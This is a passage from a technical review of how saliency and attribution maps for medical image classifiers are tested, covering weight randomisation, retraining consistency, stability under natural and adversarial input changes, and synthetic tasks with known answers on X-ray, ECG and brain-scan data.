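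Strong signals also tend to survive random weights. Binder and colleagues proved this for a single neuron that sums its inputs using random weights centred on zero. If half of the inputs are at least ten times as large as the other half, their formula gives at most about a 3% chance that the weaker half contributes more. The regions that activate the early layers most will therefore usually dominate the map, whatever layers follow.

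Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, the network's scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. The heatmap also barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed.

### Noise and the similarity score

The similarity measure can reward a method for being noisy. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

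SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). With variances of 0.04 and a C₂ of 0.0009, that is about 0.01. A low score counts as good here, so a method that drew a fresh random map every time would do almost perfectly.

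Binder and colleagues argue that this helps gradients, which in deep networks fluctuate from pixel to pixel much like noise. It would explain why two tests of correctness gave them contradictory results. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order under weight randomisation. Blurring patches has its own problems, as they admit, but it at least tests the trained network. Nobody would use a network with random weights, and they find it unclear what the size of the change in its map measures. They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but recommend using the randomisation test only for a yes-or-no answer, not to rank methods that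 pass by how much their maps changed.

### Proposed repairs

Binder and colleagues suggest scoring only the parts of the image that the early layers respond to, or leaving out what passes through the skip connections, though they concede that these corrections are hard to define for networks in general. A simpler change is to start randomising at the input, or to compare the trained network only with a completely random one. Binder and colleagues also rescale each map by its typical magnitude, because dividing by its range lets a single extreme pixel determine the scale.

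Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two new versions of the test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), addresses the noise by averaging each network's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then comparing the trained network's average with the randomised one's. Gradient-based methods then looked worse, as Binder and colleagues would predict. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to explain a small part of the gap. SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies, so the test no longer evaluates the plain gradient as a doctor would see it.

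Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and takes the relative rise after full randomisation:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its map should be more disordered. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A map of pure noise is equally disordered before and after randomisation, so it should score about zero and lose its unfair advantage. However, a histogram doesn't record where the attribution scores are in the map. If randomisation only moved a bright area from the left lung to the right, the score would also be zero despite this large change.

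This version moved Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. It generally ranked a random map lower than the original test did, but in some settings the random map still ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1, based on whether results stayed similar after a minor disturbance of the image or network and changed after a severe one. The original test came first in none of 16 comparisons, but its average score of 0.61 was only modestly below those of the smooth version (0.62) and the efficient version (0.65). Every attribution method they examined changed to some degree when the weights became random, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

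### Training the network again

To test consistency across training runs, researchers train two networks that differ only in their random starting weights and compare their maps for the same patient. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) places this test under the Co-12 property of consistency and also suggests shuffling the order of the training images.

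If the maps differ, either the explanation method is unreliable or the two networks work differently. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that changing the random initialisation, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training) led to different explanations. This happened both with methods based on gradients and with methods that alter the input, so the paper concludes that the networks had learned different features.

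When a scan contains several signs of the same disease, a network may rely on one sign and a retrained copy on another, as in the theorem of Caraker and colleagues. If so, correct attribution maps for the two networks must disagree.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. Integrated gradients meets this requirement because it uses only the slope of the output along the path from the baseline. If its maps for two training runs differ, the networks must compute different functions, but the difference may be trivial. For example, the outputs of f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) never differ by more than 0.01, yet the slope of f is always 1 while the slope of g varies between −4 and 6. Two networks can therefore agree on every diagnosis and rely on the same anatomy but have very different gradient maps.

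Exchanging two networks' maps directly checks whether the networks rely on different regions. If deleting the region highlighted in network A's map lowers A's prediction but not B's, the networks differ and their maps should too. Jain and colleagues came close to this experiment with their transformer. It depended more on the regions in its own map than on those in its twin's, so some of the disagreement between the maps evidently reflected differences between the networks.

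Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that the maps are good either. An edge detector gives the same picture for every run, so it would get a perfect score. It would fail the weight-randomisation test, whereas random noise passes that test and fails the retraining test, so the two tests are most useful together. Even correct maps can agree when the models use different information. Two ECG networks may both highlight the T wave, the small hump after each main spike, when one responds to its height and the other to when it ends.

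How much consistency across training runs matters depends on what the heatmaps are for. A hospital that uses one network needs heatmaps that are correct for that network, even if a retrained copy would produce different ones. But a researcher who hopes to discover a new sign of disease from heatmaps has a problem if the sign disappears when the network is retrained.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

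The first influential attempt to apply both tests to radiology was Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used 10,675 chest X-rays from a collection on pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and 14,863 from one on pneumonia, and set four requirements for a trustworthy map:

- It should locate the disease better than a fixed map that averages the radiologists' markings over all the training and validation images.
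- It should change when the weights become random. The SSIM between the old and new maps had to fall below the average for 50 pairs of maps from different patients.
- It should be repeatable, with an SSIM above 0.5 between two training runs of the same network.
- It should be reproducible, with an SSIM above 0.5 between networks of two different designs.

In the table, the first answer is for pneumothorax and the second for pneumonia.

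| Method | Locates disease | Changes with random weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| SmoothGrad | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Integrated gradients | no / no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | no / no | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
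| XRAI | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | no / no | yes / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | no / no | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / yes |

Every method failed at least one requirement on each collection, but Grad-CAM, XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM each failed only one for pneumonia. Arun and colleagues also set a stricter standard, the performance of networks trained specifically to mark the disease. Only XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia exceeded it, at 0.836 against 0.802. That standard is hard to meet for repeatability because two networks that learn from the same radiologists' markings are likely to produce the same markings.

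Guided Backpropagation passed the weight test on both collections, while the plain gradient failed it for pneumothorax. Adebayo and colleagues had found the opposite. One reason is probably that each method had its own pass mark, based on how similar its maps of different patients were. Gradient maps are so speckled that any two of them have a low SSIM, which makes their pass mark hard to reach.

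Noise lowers SSIM, which helps a method in the weight test, where its map should change, but hurts it in the repeatability test, where the map should stay the same. SmoothGrad had the lowest repeatability on both collections (0.176 and 0.270), and XRAI, which scores whole regions, had the highest. But XRAI also failed the weight test both times, so some of its stability may come from how it divides the image rather than from what the networks learned.

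The strangest result was that, for pneumonia, SmoothGrad and the smoothed version of integrated gradients matched the radiologists' boxes better when the network had random weights than when it was fully trained. Arun and colleagues sensibly advised researchers who want to locate a disease to train a network for that purpose. Their study is weaker evidence of whether the maps describe the classifiers. They point out that a chest tube is a good sign of a collapsed lung and lies mostly outside the marked area. A correct map could therefore fail the first requirement.

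### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

The largest medical study of this kind, *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, March 2026), used 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients of the University Medical Center Utrecht. Software had reduced each ten-second recording to one representative heartbeat. Arends and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise each of nine diagnoses: normal (sinus) rhythm, atrial fibrillation, slow and fast sinus rhythm, first-degree atrioventricular block, left and right bundle branch block, low voltage and an enlarged left ventricle. They trained each one ten times from different random starts, which gave them 90 networks. The average area under the curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They applied 12 attribution methods to a test set of 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

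Their first experiment compared the methods with one another on the same network and ECG. The correlation between maps was as high as 0.96 for two closely related methods, GradientSHAP (which approximates Shapley values with gradients) and a smoothed form of integrated gradients. It was low between all the different families of methods. Grad-CAM's maps had little in common even with those of Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from Grad-CAM. Arends and colleagues do not consider this disagreement a failure, since the methods measure different quantities, but it means a doctor's impression of a network may depend on which method its developer chose.

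The second experiment compared maps from different training runs. SmoothGrad's maps agreed most, with an average correlation of 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM's least, with 0.29. Most methods lay between 0.41 and 0.65. Grad-CAM's correlation varied most from case to case, with a standard deviation of 0.39. The average over all methods was 0.57 even for normal rhythm, where one might expect only a few parts of the heartbeat to matter. The paper gives an overall average of 0.52, which seems inconsistent with its averages for single diagnoses, which range from 0.54 to 0.62.

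These results nearly reverse the order on chest X-rays, where SmoothGrad was the least repeatable method and Guided Grad-CAM one of the better ones. The data are heartbeats instead of X-rays, and the networks differ too. The measure also changed from SSIM to ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which doesn't compare local patches. Reports of a method's consistency should therefore name the measure used.

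Arends and colleagues regard the disagreement as a weakness of the explanations and cite the requirement that equivalent networks get equal attributions. But their networks were equally accurate, which is a much weaker condition than giving the same output for every input. They also suggest that different random starts lead to different but equally valid solutions, but they report no exchange of maps between networks that would show how much of the variation this explains. Their conclusion that such maps are a doubtful basis for discovering new features holds whether the variation comes from the explanations or from the networks.

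The third experiment randomised the weights of a single atrial fibrillation network layer by layer, starting from the output. The correlation with the original maps dropped within the first three steps for all methods, at the same rate as the network's accuracy, and ended near zero for most. Saliency (the study's name for the plain gradient), SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation declined more slowly and kept some correlation even after full randomisation. No learned weights were left, so the remaining correlation must come from the ECG, the network's design or the attribution method. Captum, the software library used in the study, takes the absolute value of plain gradients by default, and maps without signs tend to stay more alike. Some of SmoothGrad's agreement across training runs may also be unrelated to what the networks learned.

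The last experiment was a deletion test modelled on ROAD. It replaced the highest-ranked points of each ECG in 30 steps of 1%. With 30% of the points replaced, the area under the curve had fallen to about 0.50 (chance level) for SmoothGrad. It was about 0.65 for the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP (another approximation of Shapley values), about 0.75 for most other methods, and still 0.92 for Grad-CAM.

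SmoothGrad thus did best on deletion, although its maps never became fully independent of the originals under random weights. Grad-CAM lost almost all its correlation when the weights were random, as a good method should, yet the networks could largely do without the points it ranked highest. Arends and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Grad-CAM's maps are only weakly connected to what the networks rely on. The order of the methods supports this interpretation, but the size of the drops is harder to judge because the paper describes no control that deletes the same number of randomly chosen points. Grad-CAM's coarse maps also select long stretches of the heartbeat, and deleting these may disturb a network less than deleting scattered points.

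## Changing the input slightly: tests of continuity

Tests of continuity alter the scan slightly without changing the trained network. Suppose a hospital compresses an X-ray to save storage space. A radiologist sees no difference between the two files, and the network gives both a 90% probability of pneumonia, but the heatmap highlights the left lung for one file and the right lung for the other. A doctor who used the heatmap to decide where to look more closely would examine a different lung depending on how the hospital stored the image.

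### Two formulas

The usual measures record how far the map moves when the input moves a little. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced infidelity, describe two of them. For an input x, an attribution Φ and changes δ no larger than r, the local Lipschitz ratio is

L = max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

and the maximum sensitivity is

S = max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖.

The double bars stand for size, usually the square root of the summed squares. Over all allowed input changes, S is the largest change in the map and L is the largest ratio of map change to input change. Lower is better for each. If an input change of 0.1 moves the map by 0.5, the ratio is 5. S can't exceed r × L, where r is the size of the largest allowed input change, so if r is 0.1 and L is 5, no allowed change moves the map by more than 0.5.

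Nobody can try every possible change, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum sensitivity by drawing changes at random. This estimate can't exceed the true maximum. On a scan with thousands of pixels, it may well be too low, because random noise can miss the pattern of changes that would disturb the map most. Both measures also depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score in a map by ten makes the map look ten times as stable, so researchers need to put maps on a common scale before comparing methods.

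A map that never changes explains nothing, yet it gets a perfect score of zero on both measures. A map can also score badly because it is correct. The earlier function g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) has a slope of 6 at x = 0 and −4 at x = 0.0063, although its output rises by only 0.0063 between those points. The plain gradient gives both slopes correctly, and its ratio for this change is about 1,600. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score equal to the output, so its ratio is 1.

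Averaging the gradient over one full wave of the sine gives 1, which describes g better for any larger change. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that for real networks, averaging a map over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most cases, as long as they did not average too much.

Neither formula includes the prediction. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) argues that a map may reasonably change when the predicted class changes, and that a measure that doesn't account for this does not distinguish an unstable explanation from an unstable network.

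### Natural, geometric and deliberate changes

Natural changes come from how hospitals take, store and label images, and include sensor noise, compression, differences in contrast between scanners, and text stamped on the image. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested stamped marks by adding dates and logos to photographs of the retina. It examined explanations based on regions for named concepts, such as blood vessels, rather than scores for single pixels. In one set of results, the vessel regions before and after a date was added overlapped by 0.66 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. With a logo, the overlap was only 0.25 to 0.43.

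Realistic changes are harder to define for patient records. If a test adds independent noise to two blood pressure readings, the diastolic value may end up above the systolic one. The network was never trained on such patients, so an erratic attribution for one is weak evidence about real patients. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, therefore generate test cases that follow the distribution of the real data. They left LIME out of their experiments because it draws a new random sample each time it runs, so even two runs on the same, unaltered patient can give a feature scores with opposite signs.

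Geometric changes, such as rotating or shifting the image, move the anatomy. A correct attribution map has to move with it, so a fair test must align the maps for the original and changed images before comparing them.

To change the input deliberately, a program searches for an alteration, too faint for a person to notice, that disturbs the map as much as possible while the diagnosis stays the same. A scanner is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance, so these tests don't measure how often maps fail in a hospital, but they come closer than random noise to the worst case in the two formulas. They also show that someone could deceive an auditor by making a biased network appear to rely on sensible anatomy.

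### Ten methods on skin, retinal and chest images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) compared natural and deliberate changes in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, where "robustness" means continuity. They used 10,015 images of skin lesions, 109,309 scans of the retina and 5,856 chest X-rays of children, all at 224 × 224 pixels. Four convolutional networks and four transformers each classified 91% to 95% of the test images correctly. The researchers applied eight attribution methods to the convolutional networks and two others to the transformers. Those two were AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Grad-CAM++ combined with LibraGrad, which corrects a transformer's gradients.

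They lowered the contrast of every test image, compressed it as a JPEG file, or added speckle noise. They also tested a deliberate change designed to lower the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. This took more computation, so they applied it to 100 random images for each method. It could alter each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels and had to leave the predicted class unchanged.

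They compared the maps before and after each change in three ways. The first is the Euclidean distance between the two maps, which favours maps with few bright pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the distance is 112 if a map that is fully bright over a quarter of the image vanishes, but only 22 if the map is bright over 1% of it. The second is SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity index used in the randomisation tests.

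The third measure, convolution density agreement, is new and gives credit when attribution moves to a nearby pixel. It replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, then divides by the total so that the values become shares D. The score is

ρ = 1 − JSD(D₁, D₂),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

Suppose each map has a single bright pixel, which the averaging turns into a 3 × 3 block. If the two pixels are side by side, the blocks share six of their nine cells and ρ is 0.67. If they are two pixels apart, ρ is 0.33, and at three or more pixels it is zero. The averaging therefore gives credit only for shifts of one or two pixels, which are very small on an image 224 pixels wide.

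ρ can also be high despite large changes if the maps are diffuse. For example, if one map has 25% of its attribution spread evenly over the left half of the chest and 75% over the right half, and a second map has the proportions reversed, their ρ is about 0.81. A radiologist would nevertheless say that the maps highlight opposite lungs. The paper doesn't report the typical ρ for maps of two different patients, which would help readers interpret its values.

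The table shows results for one convolutional network, ResNet-50, on the skin images. The first number in each pair is SSIM and the second is ρ, and higher is better for both.

| Change | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 91% | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.36 / 0.82 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
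| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.25 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.23 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.83 |

SmoothGrad was the most stable under deliberate changes to the input. Across the four convolutional networks and three collections, its SSIM ranged from 0.62 to 0.93, compared with 0.27 to 0.45 for the plain gradient. Repetto and colleagues interpret the plain gradient's higher ρ as a sign that its maps often keep their overall structure, but it may only mean that the maps before and after the change are both spread over most of the image. On the transformers, AttnLRP (0.53 to 1.00) was far more stable than LibraGrad (0.27 to 0.59).

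Under natural changes, Grad-CAM++ usually had the highest ρ, and on ResNet-50 it also had the highest SSIM. But on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, lowering the contrast of skin images reduced Grad-CAM++'s SSIM to 0.58, while SmoothGrad's was 0.82. Stability therefore depends on the combination of network and attribution method. *Position* (2026), which discusses medical image classifiers, argues that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them.

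The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. On one transformer, when the skin images were JPEG-compressed, AttnLRP scored higher than LibraGrad on SSIM (0.76 versus 0.42) but lower on ρ (0.59 versus 0.79). Repetto and colleagues conclude that no method is best by every measure under natural changes.

SmoothGrad's SSIM in the table is oddly constant, at 0.61 or 0.62 whether the disturbance is some loss of contrast, heavy noise or a deliberate attack. Because SmoothGrad uses random noise, two runs on the same image already give slightly different maps, so much of the change may come from this randomness rather than the disturbance. Running the method twice on each unaltered image would show how much, but the paper describes no such control.

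The results for compression and speckle noise are harder to interpret because the networks also became less accurate. On the chest X-rays, speckle noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 94% to 64%. Many predictions must have changed, and it would be reasonable for their maps to change too, but the paper doesn't mention excluding these images. The contrast test is fairer because accuracy hardly changed. The deliberate test kept the predicted class the same by design, but its probability could still have fallen, for example from 95% to 55%.

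### Keeping only unchanged predictions

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared maps only if the predicted class was the same before and after the change. They used about 70,000 everyday photographs from three collections, four networks and five changes: a 15-degree rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, higher brightness, random noise and JPEG compression. Their score is the average of three measures: SSIM, the rank correlation of all the attribution scores (rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation), and the overlap between the positions of the 100 highest scores in each map. The overlap is the number of shared positions divided by the number of distinct positions across both sets. If the maps share 50 of their top 100, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

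Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every network and collection. On ImageNet, the largest collection, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.46 for integrated gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME. Among the parts of the score, Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.97, but its overlap was 0.31, meaning only about half of the top 100 positions stayed the same. For integrated gradients the overlap was 0.06, or about 11 positions in 100. A doctor who looks only at the brightest spot would therefore see much more change than one who looks at the whole map.

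The filter excluded most of the data. On average, the predicted class stayed the same in 34.5% of cases after noise, 30.9% after rotation, 1.0% after compression, 0.8% after higher brightness and 0.1% after the shift. The networks had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs and were not retrained for the other two collections, so many of their predictions on those images were probably fragile from the start. The retention figures contain an error. The paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but the highest rates it lists for the five changes average only 41%.

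The paper's main comparison between types of change is therefore mostly between rotation and noise, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. Geometric changes scored 0.50, changes in brightness and noise 0.56, and compression 0.58. From these scores, they conclude that tests with noise alone make attributions look too stable. But they don't describe rotating the maps back before comparing them. After a 15-degree rotation, a spot 100 pixels from the centre lies about 26 pixels from its original position, so without this step, a map that follows the spot perfectly would score lower.

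Such a comparison also favours coarse maps. Grad-CAM's grid in this study had 7 × 7 cells for most of the networks, each covering a square 32 pixels wide, so a movement of 26 pixels can leave a bright area largely in place. Integrated gradients scores every pixel separately, so a fine line that moves by 26 pixels no longer overlaps its original position. Researchers would have to align the maps before applying this benchmark to scans, because patients never lie in exactly the same position twice.

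### When the map should change

If a small change to the input takes the predicted probability of a collapsed lung from 67% to 2%, a doctor would expect the explanation to change as well. This expectation conflicts with simple measures of stability, because any smoothing that makes a map more stable may also hide a real change in what the network computes.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure that covers both requirements in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. Prediction–saliency correlation (PSC) is the correlation between how much each prediction changes and how much its map changes, both measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose the predictions for three altered X-rays change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The PSC is 1 if the maps change by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, but −0.79 if they change by 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues regard values above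 0.5 as high.

Researchers trained two convolutional networks to detect five findings on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and tested seven attribution methods on 202 images. In the first experiment, they searched for faint changes to the images that would reverse the prediction but preserve the map. The area under the curve fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the networks were wrong almost every time. Yet the new maps resembled the old ones, with an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.76 to 0.88 depending on the method and network. The prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) was between 0.02 and 0.26.

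In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the predictions the same and pulled each map towards an arbitrary target, a square in the top right corner. The area under the curve stayed at 0.88. The SSIM between the new and the original maps was only 0.32 to 0.54, while the SSIM between the new maps and the target was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and higher for every other method. The PSC was at most 0.13. They reached similar conclusions in both experiments with a third network and 7,022 brain MRI images.

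The researchers searched for images on which maps and predictions do not change together, so these low correlations do not mean that the two are unrelated on ordinary scans. A low PSC is also hard to avoid in the second experiment, because the predictions barely change and so give the changes in the maps almost no variation to correlate with. The SSIM values are better evidence in that experiment, and they show that a map can highlight a corner of the film while the diagnosis stays the same.

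The first experiment has a different weakness, which is that Jensen–Shannon divergence compares shares, not totals. It treats maps with scores of 8, 1 and 1 and of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 as identical. A complete attribution should shrink in this way if the network's output still depends on the same part of the lung but the evidence there is much weaker. Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum for display removes the same information. Some of the apparent failure to respond may therefore come from how the researchers, and most software, compare and draw the maps.

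Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype for reading chest X-rays, whose inner workings they could not access. They altered images using three networks of their own and gave these to the prototype. Its average area under the curve for four findings fell by 8.6%, while its maps kept an SSIM above 0.88. This shows that such images can affect a product whose design is secret. The result is weaker evidence against the prototype's maps. Because the average drop was so small, many individual predictions may hardly have changed, and their maps should then have stayed the same.

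Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays and tried to pick out the altered one in each pair. The radiologist with 15 years of experience was right in 44.8% of pairs and the one with two years in 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to see and that experience may help. A score of 44.8% is compatible with guessing, which would give 50%, but 23.3% is much too low for guessing if the reader had to answer every time. The less experienced radiologist may have noticed a difference and consistently mistaken the original for the altered image.

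### Scanning the same person again

Repeat scans test continuity with the variation that hospitals encounter. *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used scans from a long-running study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Functional MRI records activity across the brain over several minutes. The model predicted scores on two cognitive tests from the correlations in activity between 200 brain regions, which belong to seven large systems, such as the visual system. To explain a prediction, the researchers removed all the correlations involving one system at a time and recorded how the predicted score changed, which gave each person a ranking of the seven systems.

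They first split single recordings from 132 people into odd and even time points and compared the two rankings, which had a rank correlation of about 0.95. They then compared the first scans of 74 people with scans from the same people's later visits (205 pairs), and the correlation fell to about 0.61. Swapping only the first and fourth systems in a ranking gives a correlation of 0.68, so the typical difference between visits was a little larger than that swap.

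Comparing one person's first scan with another person's later scans still gave a correlation of 0.46 to 0.47, so most of the agreement between visits comes from a pattern that everyone shares, and only about 0.15 is specific to the person. Part of the shared pattern follows from the method, because removing either of two systems also removes the connection between them. The network also explained only 5% of the variation in one test and 9% in the other, and it may have responded mainly to features common to the whole group.

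Bhat and colleagues recommend treating the result from a single session as an upper limit and always reporting the comparison between different people. That comparison would be just as useful for heatmaps, because whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on how similar the maps of two different people are.

Instability may account for only part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.61. Half of the visits were at least two years apart, and in that time a person's brain, and with it the correct explanation, may have changed. The researchers also corrected the single-session data for differences between scanning protocols, but did not correct the repeat scans. Scanning each person twice within a few days, on the same machine, would distinguish unstable attributions from changes in the brain.

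## Tasks built so that the right explanation is known

None of the tests so far involves comparing a heatmap with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary classifier. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a task in which only one part of each image predicts the answer. They then train a network until it predicts well and check whether its heatmap highlights all of that part (completeness) and nothing else (correctness).

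Adding a signal to the images does not guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its X-rays. A network trained on images from this centre and from a general hospital could learn to look for the timestamp. But it could instead learn to recognise tumours, in which case a correct map would not highlight the timestamp. They found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, in which the background of each photograph matched the animal, a dog or a bird. A network could classify these photographs accurately from the animal alone, but the benchmark's designers assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

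Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by making the other evidence less reliable. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability r and otherwise swap it. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Next they add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image that now has the positive label. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random with respect to the original content, so a network with 95% accuracy must be relying almost entirely on the watermark.

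With r = 0.8, the network can use both the watermark and the original content, but the watermark's Shapley value is still at least 70% of the total. Adding the watermark first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it after the original content raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%. Its average gain is therefore at least 35 of the 50 percentage points.

They tested five attribution methods on photographs of easily confused bird species, altered with watermarks, blur, noise and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks trained with r = 0.5, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the altered area, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence,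 although the network used both. This matters in medicine because a negative result often depends on what is missing from the scan.

### Scoring a map against a known region

The share of attribution that falls in the right place has a name in medical studies, relevance mass accuracy (RMA):

RMA = (sum of |aᵢ| inside the target region) / (sum of |aᵢ| over the whole image).

If 60 of 100 units of attribution fall inside the target, RMA is 0.6. How good that score is depends on the target's size, since a map that spreads attribution evenly over the image scores 0.02 when the target fills 2% of the image and 0.5 when it fills half. The task can also test whether a map covers the whole target, but RMA doesn't measure this, so a map that puts all its attribution on one edge of the target scores a perfect 1.

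Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, add two scores for whole brain regions. They rank the regions by the 99th percentile of attribution inside each one. The true positive rate is the share of cases in which the target is among the top three. With about 100 regions, a random order would put the target there in about 3% of cases. The false positive rate is how often attribution more than 2 centimetres from the target exceeds the 99th percentile of attribution within that distance.

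### Brain scans with a known answer

Siegel and colleagues used MRI scans from about 45,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They left the scans unaltered and changed what the network had to predict, because a network trained on scans with artificial lesions may learn to detect the editing.

The researchers started with ten measurements of individual brain regions, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the thickness of a fold of the cortex. These measurements correlate with features elsewhere in the brain, so a network could estimate the volume of the hippocampus from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that are much easier to see. To prevent this, the researchers took up to several hundred other brain measurements, left out those related to the target measurement, and computed the main patterns in how the rest vary together. They then subtracted the part of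 the target that these patterns predict. They chose the number of patterns by eye, stopping when the remaining value correlated mainly with the brightness of the target region. They used 15 to 75 patterns for structures deep in the brain and 100 to 425 for the cortex.

To check the result, they blanked out the target region and a margin around it in every scan, then trained networks on what was left. They scored the networks by R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. R² fell from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, and from 0.27 to 0.00 for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold of the cortex. The brain stem was the exception. Its R² fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so much of the signal was still available outside the blanked-out area.

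The paper gives the margin as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another, which affects what the check proves. If the margin was 20 mm, the signal may lie up to 20 mm from the target, yet RMA counts attribution more than 2 mm outside the target as misplaced. The false positive rate allows for the wider margin, so it is the safer measure.

The other three stages are progressively closer to medical practice:

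- In two "artificial diseases", a person counts as a patient if one measurement is high and another is low. For example, the first disease combines a large gyrus rectus, a fold at the front of the brain, with a small caudate.
- In the lesion task, the network predicts the total volume of white-matter lesions, which are bright spots linked to stroke and dementia. The reference is a map of each person's lesions drawn by software.
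- In the brain-age task, the network predicts a person's age. No correct map exists, so the researchers compared each map's top 17 regions with 17 regions that a published analysis had linked to ageing.

The artificial diseases provide a stronger guarantee than the paper claims. After the researchers excluded people with intermediate values, about a quarter of those remaining were patients. If the two measurements are independent, as that share suggests, a network that used only one region could identify half of the people as healthy but would have to guess for the rest, so its accuracy could not exceed about 75%. The trained networks reached 83% and 80%, so they must have used both regions. However, RMA does not take this into account, because a map that highlights only one region can still score 1.

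The lesion task has no such guarantee, since a network might estimate lesion volume partly from other signs of ageing. Comparing the map with the literature, as in the brain-age task, tests coherence rather than correctness.

### SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

The table shows the results for eight single-region tasks. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), it gives the range over four common sets of rules.

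| Measurement to predict | Grad-CAM, true positives | LRP, false positives | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pallidum | 71% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Brightness of the putamen | 0% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Volume of the caudate | 84% | 29–59% | 0% |
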